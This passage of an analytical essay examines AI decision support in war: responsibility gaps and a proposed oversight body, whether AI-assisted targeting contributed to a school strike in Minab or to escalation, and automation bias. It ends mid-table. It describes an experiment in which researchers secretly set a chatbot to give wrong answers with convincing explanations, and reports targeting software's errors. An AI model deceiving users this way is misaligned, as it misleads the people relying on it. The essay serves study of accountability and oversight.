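Decision support will therefore rarely leave nobody to blame, but the blame is likely to fall short of the harm. The minister should perhaps have asked what the tests covered, and the integrator should perhaps have tried the software on an exercise, but these are small faults compared with thousands of deaths. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whose view Danaher summarises, would deny that this is a gap. He would say that people can answer for any harm that traces back to them, and that it is a mistake to demand someone to blame for other harm, such as the damage from an earthquake. But a war, unlike an earthquake, begins with people's choices, and in this case they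 had chosen to rely on the software.

A European Commission report on self-driving vehicles, which Danaher describes, distinguishes several responsibility gaps. When harm occurs, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame, nobody to pay compensation, or nobody who had a duty to prevent it.

The minister can explain himself to parliament. His state can compensate the families across the border, but international law may not require it to. In a policy brief in Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, from an Australian National University project, Ashley Deeks expects that a state that uses force because of an AI error will usually have broken international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or it has another recognised excuse. If a court accepted such a defence here, the families might receive nothing.

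Nobody in the ministry had the job of finding out whether the software could distinguish an exercise from an attack. Of these problems, this missing duty is the easiest to fix.

### Sienknecht's oversight body

Proxy responsibility means taking responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or of a machine, that cannot bear responsibility itself, much as a dog owner answers for a bite. In the 2024 conference paper *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility*, Sienknecht argued that it is ethically unacceptable for a state to use lethal force when there is no one responsible to blame for any wrongdoing.

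Since nobody is naturally in the position of an owner towards a ministry's software, Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body. In her brief for the ANU project, she places it inside the military organisation, alongside existing departments, with strong links to politics, the law and the economy. Its members would include experts in law, ethics and technology, as well as developers, integrators, decision-makers and people from civil society. The body would advise the groups involved in a decision to use force, and she also sees it as a form of democratic oversight. She claims it would create the conditions for assigning proxy responsibility to individuals.

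Her brief does not specify when the body would act or what its members would answer for. In one workable arrangement, the body would review the test results and training data before the software enters service, then list the situations in which the ministry may rely on the software. In a crisis it would check whether the situation was on the list, and afterwards it would investigate what went wrong. Each member would answer for the quality of his or her own review.

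In the invented ministry, a member in charge of testing would have asked the integrator which situations his tests left out. The minister would then have seen the 85 per cent figure beside a warning that nobody had tested the software on large exercises. If she had approved the tests without reading them, an investigator could blame her for that particular failure.

### A fair target or a volunteer scapegoat

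Accepting responsibility in advance can make someone answerable for things that are not her fault. A person who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, and this is fair because she knew the terms and could have refused. Politicians, too, sometimes answer for failures that were not their fault. Lord Carrington, Britain's foreign secretary, resigned in April 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and an official review later found no grounds for blaming the government for the invasion.

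However, people cannot transfer guilt by agreement. If a member of the oversight body promises to take the blame for whatever the software does, her promise gives her a duty, but it does not make her a wrongdoer when the software fails. To blame her fairly, an investigator must still show that she contributed to the failure, could have foreseen it and could have done something about it.

Members would therefore need access to the test data, enough time and expert help to study it, a guarantee that their objections reach the minister, and the freedom to turn the job down. It would then be reasonable to blame a member who missed an obvious flaw. A member who lacked these protections would be a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame for a system she did not control. Because Sienknecht's body is advisory, its members can fairly answer for bad advice, but not for a war they warned against or were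 not consulted about.

Leaders could abuse even a well-designed body. A minister might blame the experts who cleared the software, just as he might otherwise blame the software for his decision to attack. Members who fear blame might attach so many warnings to every assessment that ministers stop reading them. The problem of many hands could also recur within the body if a dozen members approve a system together and each blames the others. The body could reduce that risk by making one named person responsible for each question and recording dissent. Sienknecht has good reason to include developers, who know the software best, but they should probably give evidence without voting on their own product.

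### Whether the body could work within hours

Some decisions to go to war allow plenty of time. The February attack on Iran followed failed negotiations, so an oversight body could have examined any AI forecasts well before Trump gave the order. But an apparent missile launch may leave only minutes, which is too little time for a committee to meet.

Delay can also weaken deterrence. In another brief for the ANU project, Osonde Osoba describes a hypothetical state whose slow procedures for responsible AI lengthen its decisions. An adversary might attack if it expected to finish before the state could respond. Osoba still thinks that even simple governance programmes could encourage accountability, provided they balance it with efficiency.

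The best answer is for the body to do most of its work before a crisis. One member could then be on call during it. If the body had already ruled that the software was unreliable during exercises, she could tell the hypothetical minister so within minutes. But she would probably know as little as he did if the body had never considered exercises.

She could also help only if somebody called her, and the officers preparing to board the Chinese ship would have had no reason to call if they did not know that a chatbot was involved. A label on the report saying so would have helped them more than a committee.

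The body would also struggle to learn from experience. Müller and colleagues note that a failed AI recommendation to start a war is nearly impossible to prove wrong, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The hypothetical minister could insist that the exercise was cover for an attack. The body could still learn something by testing the software on past exercises and known false alarms, where the outcome is clear.

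### Too many people to blame

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the responsibility gap does not exist. He thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm, and the difficulty is how to deal with them all in practice.

Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. He argues that people are answerable for a harm, even if they were not careless, if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against that type of harm. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who took every precaution kills a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

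Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when a person fails to do something they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians becomes a duty to answer to the parents. Kiener does not consider this argument conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement.

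Kiener then considers a self-driving vehicle that kills someone. Software engineers, testers, regulatory staff, interface designers and the user may all have played a part. Several people in the invented ministry may likewise have contributed. The integrator would have to explain why his tests left out exercises, and the analyst why she passed along only a percentage. The commander would have to explain why she treated her staff's agreement as independent support when they had all seen the same figure, and the minister why he did not wait. Anyone who could show due care would avoid blame but would still have to explain their actions.

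The minister fits Kiener's condition best, since he ordered the strike and his office obliged him to guard against needless war. Shoemaker's objection does not help him, because his order did reflect his judgement. The integrator is a harder case. He helped cause a false warning, and it was his job to guard against those. But it is less clear whether he caused the war, because the minister and the neighbour's government both made choices after his work was done.

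Kiener's argument also leaves part of the original worry in place. It shows that many people may have to explain themselves, but not that their blame is in proportion to the harm. If all four took reasonable care, they will all explain what they did, but perhaps none of them will be to blame. Critics who want someone to blame will still see a gap, though those who mainly want to know what happened may be satisfied.

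Britain's infected blood scandal shows how many people can share the blame for one disaster. The health service gave patients contaminated blood and blood products, and about 3,000 of them died. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* describes failures by medical staff, managers, politicians and others, including bad licensing decisions and failures to investigate. It argues that many of these people deserve to answer individually for what they did, but that a list of guilty individuals can miss what was wrong with the system. The prime minister apologised on behalf of the state when the public inquiry reported in 2024, decades after most of the infections. After a war, an inquiry would also have to deal with military secrecy, and many of those entitled to an explanation would live in the country that was attacked.

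### What the Australian project recommends

If the difficulty is practical, better rules and records should reduce it. Erskine led the ANU project with funding from Australia's Department of Defence, and the briefs appeared in August 2025. Several of the recommendations concern accountability:

- Toni Erskine wants governments to state explicitly that political and military leaders, and the relevant executive and legislative bodies, remain responsible for decisions to use force. She also wants designers to build systems that users cannot easily mistake for responsible agents.
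- Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams recommend documenting what the software does and what each person working with it must do. They suggest an independent regulator to make sure that experts assess the risks properly.
- Deeks recommends contracts that let the defence department see a system's data, training process and limits. She also wants openness about reviews of AI errors, perhaps modelled on reviews of civilian casualties.
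- Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Sienknecht want rules on who is accountable if something goes wrong, along with minimum standards for developers and integrators.
- Erskine and Jenny Davis want governments to redraw chains of command and lines of accountability when AI disrupts them. They warn against cutting the time for checking AI output.

These measures would have helped in the invented case. With a contract like the one Deeks describes, the integrator might have discovered that the training data contained no large exercises. A written list of duties might have revealed that nobody was responsible for checking the data.

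Erskine's approach is in some tension with Sienknecht's. Erskine argues that AI advice "neither redirects nor dilutes" leaders' existing responsibility, which seems to leave no gap for an oversight body to fill. The two views are compatible if Erskine is describing who must answer for a war, while Sienknecht is asking who can fairly be blamed for an error hidden in the advice. Leaders would then remain answerable for the decision, and the body's members would answer for their checks on the software.

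Good records will not explain everything. Erskine and Davis acknowledge that when a system uses machine learning, auditors cannot examine some of the steps that lead to a decision. The ministry's files could show who relied on the 85 per cent figure but might never show why the software produced it.

### Whether some gaps are worth accepting

Danaher questions the assumption that responsibility gaps are always bad. His argument starts from tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. A doctor with two dying patients may have time to save only one. Whichever she chooses, she will fail the other, and she may be troubled by it for years.

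Danaher says people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, they hand it to someone else, or they make it and live with the consequences. Handing it to another person only moves the burden. A machine feels no guilt, so giving it the choice could spare everyone that burden, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result in the usual way. Danaher limits his claim to some cases and concedes that some autonomous systems make tragic choices worse.

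His argument could apply to certain decisions within a war. Suppose an air defence crew has one interceptor left and two missiles are falling on towns of similar size. It seems cruel to make a young officer choose and live with that choice for the rest of their life. A government could instead decide in advance how software should choose which missile to intercept, and the government would still be responsible for that rule.

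The decision to enter a war is often tragic, since a leader may have to choose between killing people abroad and leaving people at home in danger. But a government can usually wait, negotiate or gather more evidence, unlike a doctor who has to choose between patients in an emergency. The government also owes its citizens and the people it attacks reasons that a machine cannot give on its behalf. If software only advises, the minister still makes the choice, so he should not get the relief that Danaher has in mind.

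The burden may also do some good, because a minister who expects to live with the deaths has a strong reason to ask again where the 85 per cent came from. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines AI advice using just war theory, including the principle that a war should have a reasonable prospect of success. In his brief for the ANU project, he argues that the speed and false confidence of AI-assisted decisions dull people's sense that violence is tragic, and will probably lead to more reckless and immoral uses of force. This is a prediction, and he offers no measurement of it there, but Danaher's argument would have to show a benefit that outweighs this harm.

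## Does faster targeting cause escalation?

Renic expects AI-assisted speed to make governments more reckless. For the war with Iran, that argument involves three claims: that AI raised the rate of American strikes, that the faster rate caused errors such as the bombing of the school in Minab, and that it widened or prolonged the war. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a force could strike faster and make fewer mistakes, or make a terrible mistake that doesn't change what the enemy does next.

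### Whether AI raised the rate of strikes

US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 by roughly the sixth week. Sources date the larger figure from the one-month mark (O'Connor) to 9 April, the 41st day (Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace). Hudson counts 13,500 strikes, which may be consistent with 13,000 targets because a large target can take more than one strike.

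Maven supported almost all of those strikes, according to Hudson, though "supported" could mean anything from finding a target to drawing it on a map. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who told Bloomberg TV in March that AI had made the operation "substantially more productive", but he was describing his own company's product. Measuring how much AI added would require comparing this campaign with one by a similar force that lacked the software.

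According to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, Admiral Cooper said the opening attack on Iran was twice the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq. American planners managed the 2003 bombing without Maven, which cut the staff needed for targeting a hundredfold in the exercise that CSET studied. The comparison is rough, but if staff work had been the main limit on strikes, a saving that large should have produced much more than a doubling. The scale of an attack also depends on how many aircraft, ships and missiles are available.

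The push for speed is also older than Maven. In CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella say that in the Second World War it could take weeks or months to turn aerial photographs into a target. In 2000, the head of the US Air Combat Command said he wanted to destroy newly found targets within "single-digit minutes". By 2002, a single armed drone could both find a man and fire at him.

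The widely repeated figure of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour exaggerates what AI has achieved. The Army set it as a goal in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, and Vision of Humanity suggests that Cooper's remarks about speed confirm that forces have reached it. But that rate would mean 24,000 decisions a day, and US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the busiest reported day of the war. The goal may not concern strikes at all. NDTV describes it as sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe, which is much easier to do quickly.

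AI very probably helped US forces strike faster, especially in matching weapons to targets and drawing up new target lists after each wave. Officials have not published an estimate of how much it helped.

### What a strike rate reveals about review

John Arquilla, a defence analyst, blames the deaths in Minab on the US Air Force's "obsession" with tempo. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), he calculates that, at an average of about 500 targets a day, each got just under three minutes of thought. The first day's 1,000 targets work out at one every 86 seconds.

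But that is the interval between targets for the whole force, and many people can review targets at once. If 20 teams shared the work around the clock, each team would review 50 targets a day and have about 29 minutes per target.

| Targets per day | One team in sequence | 20 teams in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (first day) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 500 (Arquilla's average) | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
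| 342 (13,000 in 38 days) | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |

The figure of 20 teams is an illustration, since the Pentagon has not disclosed how many it had. Some steps are also harder to divide among more people. If one general approves every target, adding analysts does not give him more time, though he can approve targets in batches.

The calculation also leaves out any review before the day of the strike. Most fixed targets in Iran probably came from Central Command's long-standing list, but officials added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The day's total counts each target once, however much review it had. An analyst might have spent a week on one coastal radar station in 2023 and a lawyer an hour on it in January, leaving five minutes for a last check, while another station might have been added the night before with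 no real review.

A low rate doesn't show that targets were reviewed carefully either. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets said he did "dozens of them every day", and fifty such reviews would take only about 17 minutes.

Long preparation is also dangerous because a record can go out of date before it is used, as seems to have happened in Minab.

### The school in Minab

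On the morning of 28 February, teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school learned that the war had begun and started calling parents to collect their children. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less. The first missile hit at about 11.20, according to Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal moved some pupils to the prayer room and that a second missile then hit that area. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes.

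The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this conflict, according to Just Security. Trump at first blamed Iran. On 9 March he said Iran might have its own Tomahawks, but The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that no American official offered evidence for this. Two days later the press reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault.

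Early reports put the death toll at 165 or 168. In April the county prosecutor lowered it to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars has since identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. Members of the U.S. Senate still used a figure of at least 175 in July. The counts based on names are better evidence than the early totals, which AFP could not check because its reporters were unable to reach the site (*What we know about alleged strike on Iran school*, 2026). Most reports call it a girls' school, but boys had classes on the ground floor, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

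The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force. A fence went up between the school and the compound between 2013 and 2016. By the day of the strike, the school had its own entrances, a website, and a playground with sports markings that satellites could see, but American intelligence records still listed it as a Guards facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, as reported in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

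The New York Times (2026) gives one reason the error lasted so long. The neighbouring base was naval, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had for years paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy. Then Trump made that navy a top priority of the war.

### Whether speed or software caused the error

Two press accounts, both based on unnamed officials, explain why nobody caught the stale record.

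CNN's sources said the database carried automated warnings that the intelligence was old. A senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list, according to a summary by the Turkish outlet Harici. Three sources said senior officials received messages that the information "needed to be re-vetted". Two said commanders ignored the messages out of "expediency", because they did not want a long delay to the target lists at the start of the war, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

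If this is right, it is the best evidence so far that haste contributed to the strike. But the commanders were hurrying to meet a date Washington had chosen, and the computer's warning was correct.

Bloomberg's sources put more weight on the software, describing short targeting timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to find outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Focus. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no proof its software caused the strike.

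CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be true, since an officer who skipped the database's warning may have assumed that Maven would flag anything serious. But CNN's account suggests that people overrode a working safeguard, while Bloomberg's suggests that they relied on one that did not exist.

There is much less evidence that Claude picked the school. Defense One traces the claim to Week in Worcester, a local news outlet, which quoted a Defense Department programmer as saying the department had expanded its use of "a Claude-based system". That statement does not connect Claude to this target. Klare noted that in March, officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

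A slower campaign might also have hit the school. The record had been wrong for about a decade, and for most of that time nobody was under pressure to work fast. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm reduction teams by about 90 per cent, according to the Bloomberg account in Focus. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it checked the site. Someone whose job was to look for schools might have found this one with a web search, so whoever made those cuts shares the blame with the commanders who skipped the warnings.

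### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, he submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In July senators demanded the complete, unredacted report. The Associated Press (2026) found that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school had been hit. As late as June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. O'Connor looked for published findings on 26 November and found none.

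The United Nations has said there are reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. An honest mistake about a building might not be a war crime, but a commander who was told to recheck the intelligence and did not would find it harder to argue that the mistake was honest.

On 22 September Bloomberg reported that Central Command had changed how it selects targets. Its staff now use more public data to track where civilians are, and they have made dozens of adjustments to Maven, according to the Russian outlet 72news. AI also checks more sources to determine what a building is used for. Focus reports that Palantir has built functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence and look for reasons to take a site off the target list. Some defence officials still warn privately that a repeat is quite likely.

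Central Command has therefore responded to the error by adding more AI, on the theory that software can check targets as fast as it can nominate them. This is a sensible way to catch a mistake like targeting a school that has a website, because software could find the website. But it would not stop a commander from bypassing the new warnings, as CNN reports others did with the old ones.

### Other errors, with and without AI

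The overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* made a comparable mistake in July 1988 with no AI on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when a civilian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, and the captain fired on it about seven minutes later. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system recorded it climbing.

The comparison shows that time pressure can be enough to cause a disaster. It also makes Minab harder to excuse, because the captain of the *Vincennes* believed a fighter was minutes away from attacking his ship. The target at Minab was a building that could not move, so Central Command could have left it for the second day.

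To show that a high rate of strikes generally causes more errors, one would need to compare the share of strikes that went wrong at different speeds. Those figures do not exist for Iran. *The New York Times* documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities. According to Airwars, Cooper said that no American munition was involved in 38 of these cases, all except Minab. Israel was bombing Iran at the same time, so even an accurate list of damaged schools would not give an American error rate.

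Earlier evidence gives some reason to worry. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the United States began using AI there, and found no sign that AI had reduced it. But Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so it is difficult to separate the software's effect from the policy's. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather. The software has changed a good deal since then, and the failure in Minab was not a misidentified object, since anyone who looked at the image would have seen a playground.

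### How speed could widen a war

In one sense a higher strike rate is escalation by definition, because hitting 1,000 targets in a day is more intense than hitting 100. There are three main ways it could also lead the opponent to widen the war or fight for longer.

Diplomacy takes time because a government under attack has to find out what it has lost, agree on an offer and get it to the other side, often through a mediator. If new waves of strikes arrive every few hours, the offer may be out of date before anyone reads it. A fast campaign can also kill the people who would have to accept the terms. A former Mossad agent claimed the strikes that killed Khamenei took 60 seconds.

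Speed can also make it tempting to strike first. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. If it attacks first, it is certain to lose an amount *C*. If it waits, it loses *L* if the rival attacks and nothing otherwise. On these numbers alone, it does better to attack when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Let *C* be 40. If the rival's forces are slow and *L* is 50, the threshold is 80 per cent. If fast targeting lets the rival destroy twice as much before anyone can respond, *L* rises to 100 and the threshold falls to 40 per cent. The rival can do the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

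Finally, harm provokes retaliation. If one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong place, a campaign of 13,000 targets will produce about 13 such errors, compared with about one in a campaign of 1,000. Each error may kill enough people to make compromise look shameful. Even accurate strikes can alarm the other side if there are so many that a limited operation looks like an attempt to destroy the state.

### What widened the war with Iran

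These mechanisms are plausible, but the public record of this war gives them little support.

Talks on the nuclear programme had failed before the first strike, and Trump chose to attack. During the opening campaign he threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours. Iran replied that it could hit energy and infrastructure sites across the region, and Iranian media published a list that included a nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, according to Ynet's *US general says Iran campaign ‘on plan,’ Tehran acting out of ‘desperation’*. The deadline left diplomats very little time, but Trump set it, and it had no evident connection to the speed of the kill chain.

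In July he was able to stop the strikes when he wanted to. JINSA's *Iran War Update* (2026) reports that he ordered a pause on the 24th, after thirteen consecutive nights of bombing, and told Axios that mediators had asked for it.

Fear of a first strike does not explain this war well either. The United States and Israel were far stronger than Iran, and no evidence has emerged that either side attacked early because it feared the other's software. This explanation applies better to two rivals with similar forces, such as the United States and China, each of which might expect to lose much of its fleet or missile force in the opening hours.

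Iran's retaliation widened the war, but it is difficult to link it to the rate of strikes. Iran says that it fired on the Gulf states because of the American bases there, although several of those states had refused to let the attackers use their airspace, according to New Lines. The killing of the supreme leader gave Tehran reason enough to hit back, and would have done so even if his had been the only building struck that day. A much smaller operation also caused trouble because of its timing. On 25 May, when the two sides were close to a memorandum, US forces struck targets in southern Iran. The Revolutionary Guards promised revenge, and the talks were suddenly in doubt, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay that the Bulgarian site Dnes translated.

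Even a terrible error does not always widen a war. About two weeks after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Historians disagree about how much the shootdown influenced that decision. Some think Iran's leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to fully enter the war. If so, the error may have helped end the fighting.

### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to think

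Defenders of AI decision support argue that preparing a decision faster gives the commander more time to make it. If a plan takes one minute to draft instead of twenty, he can spend the other nineteen considering how Iran will respond.

The best evidence comes from a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, described in War on the Rocks. An AI system and human planners each drew up courses of action for the same kind of problem. The system took less than a minute, while the humans took about 19 minutes. Evaluators rated 97 per cent of the system's solutions viable, compared with 48 per cent of the humans' solutions.

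The conditions favoured the software. Its vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a common format and translated the written material before the system received the problem. The trial lasted two weeks and used one vendor's tool, and nobody was jamming the network or feeding it false signals. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and it took experienced planners to spot hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable.

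The evaluators judged whether a plan was "viable" only by whether it could work given constraints such as fuel and available aircraft. A plan to destroy forty missile batteries in one night could easily pass that test and still convince Iran that an invasion was coming. The trial is good evidence that software can save planners time, but it did not test whether they use that time to make wiser decisions.

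The use of the time saved depends on the headquarters. Staff could spend it debating the enemy's likely response or producing more plans, or their superiors could decide that fewer staff are needed. War on the Rocks proposes smaller headquarters that cut the people who compile information and keep those with the experience to challenge it. But cuts can instead fall on the people who check the work, as they did with Central Command's civilian harm team. Hegseth's strategy rewards short cycle times, which gives commanders little reason to slow down once a plan is ready. Experiments on how people rely on AI can test whether officers would question a polished plan even with time to spare.

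Speed can also reduce the risk of escalation in more specific ways. Faster warnings made American aircrews safer, and a president is under less pressure to retaliate when pilots return safely. Quick, honest damage reports can also help a commander see when it is time to stop.

### Whether leaders mistook speed for success

Feldstein proposes a less direct link between tempo and a long war. He told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory in the war with Iran. On this view, a government that can hit 1,000 targets in a day comes to expect a quick surrender, so it starts a war it would otherwise have avoided or keeps bombing when it should be negotiating.

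Some official statements fit this pattern. Hegseth said that America was winning "decisively", and Cooper later said that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than forty days, according to The Washington Institute. Yet Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026) reported that in May Cooper told senators the campaign had not eliminated Iran's ability to strike its neighbours. By then most of the easy targets had gone. The remaining targets included hardened underground sites and dispersed mobile launchers, according to The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026). The number of targets destroyed measured how busy the force had been, but was a poor guide to whether Tehran would give in.

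Feldstein infers what leaders believed from what they said and how the war went. No published record shows that strike totals persuaded Trump to start the war or continue it. Governments also made this mistake long before AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay calls it the "short war" fallacy and gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as another example. The quick capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before the attack on Iran could also have encouraged hopes of a short war. The historian Phillips O'Brien argues in *AI And War Is Being Oversold Right Now* that the Pentagon's boasts about its bombing were "nonsense" and that AI was not decisive. If he is right, publicity about AI may have misled leaders more than the software did.

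When Cooper warned in July that his target list was "mostly exhausted", he was referring to the targets designated for the two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). He said that 20 per cent of the targets designated for the spring campaign remained, so his force had not run out of targets. If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80 per cent, more than 3,000 were left.

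Cooper advised that there was no point in continuing the Hormuz strikes. He said the choice was to stop or to return to major combat and finish the earlier target list. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also warned privately that a shortage of interceptors could leave American forces and allies exposed. Cooper had Maven available but did not simply use it to produce another list, and at least in July he did not treat the number of strikes as a measure of success.

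His advice suggests another way that tempo might cause escalation. A force that works through its targets quickly must sooner either stop or attack something it had spared. By 15 July, however, before Cooper gave his advice, officials were already considering wider attacks, on Iran's "strategic assets", to make it capitulate over the strait and its nuclear programme, according to JINSA. Axios' *Trump considering strikes on Iranian energy targets within days* (2026) reported that on the 31st, a week after the pause, Trump was weighing attacks on energy sites to force Iran to accept his terms. He was considering a deliberate escalation for a political purpose, after his commander had told him how little the last two weeks of bombing could still achieve.

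## Does AI advice make commanders overconfident?

A commander with time to question a plan will do so only if he suspects it might be wrong, and critics of AI decision support fear that he won't suspect anything is wrong. Automation bias and overconfidence can occur separately, but critics often use the terms interchangeably for this problem.

### Two different mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. An officer makes what psychologists call an error of commission if she approves a strike on a school because the software labels it a barracks. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a missile launcher because no alert appeared.

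A person is overconfident when she is more confident in her judgements than their accuracy warrants. Measuring overconfidence takes many judgements, because someone who is 90 per cent sure should be wrong one time in ten, and a single confident mistake may be that one time. If a person makes *n* judgements and gets *k* right, her overconfidence is her average confidence minus *k*/*n*.

Automation bias and overconfidence can occur separately. Suppose software labels 100 buildings and gets 90 right. One officer accepts every label without looking at the images, though a glance would have exposed most of the ten errors. She tells her commander that each label has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. She shows automation bias but not overconfidence, since her estimate is exactly right. A second officer ignores the software and labels the buildings himself. He says he is 90 per cent sure of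 each label but gets only 60 right. He is overconfident by 30 percentage points but shows no automation bias, since he didn't use the software.

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* were more like the second officer, because they contradicted their ship's correct reading that the airliner was climbing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Commanders also reportedly skipped correct warnings from the database before the strike on Minab.

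Making officers check the software's labels would help the first officer. The second needs to find out how often he is wrong.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. A language model's wrong answers can be as well written as its right ones, so a reader who judges by the prose has no reason to doubt the wrong ones. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people given AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are offered a reward for accuracy. This effect could make strikes more likely, since a commander's admission of uncertainty often prevents one.

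Both problems get worse when officers can't see an AI system's sources. An officer who doesn't know where a claim came from can't check it, which encourages automation bias. She also can't tell whether two reports that agree rely on the same intercepted phone call. If they do, their agreement should not make her more confident.

Even someone who would never believe a chatbot can become overconfident when AI advice comes in a trusted format. Officers learn that trained people have usually worked on a standard intelligence report, so they trust AI advice more when it looks like one.

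Time pressure may lead people to rely more on AI advice without making them more confident. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI assistance in pathology, participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. A time limit raised their average reliance on the AI's estimate from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means total agreement. Their average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. Both are small differences between averages.

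Software with a good record can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If that holds in a headquarters, Maven will make fewer errors as it improves, but officers will be less likely to catch those that remain.

### The Wharton experiments

The best-known recent evidence comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton business school. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

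In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, chosen at random, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot used it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time.

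Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Those working alone got only 46 per cent of the puzzles right. The fall in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, from 46 to 32 per cent, is a better measure. When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71 per cent.

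People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, by about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but some of that was justified, since they got slightly more answers right overall. Subtracting accuracy from confidence gives a rough measure of the excess. (It is rough because a position on a slider is not quite a probability.)

| | Average confidence | Percentage correct | Excess confidence |
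|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no AI | 65.3 | 45.8 | 19.5 |
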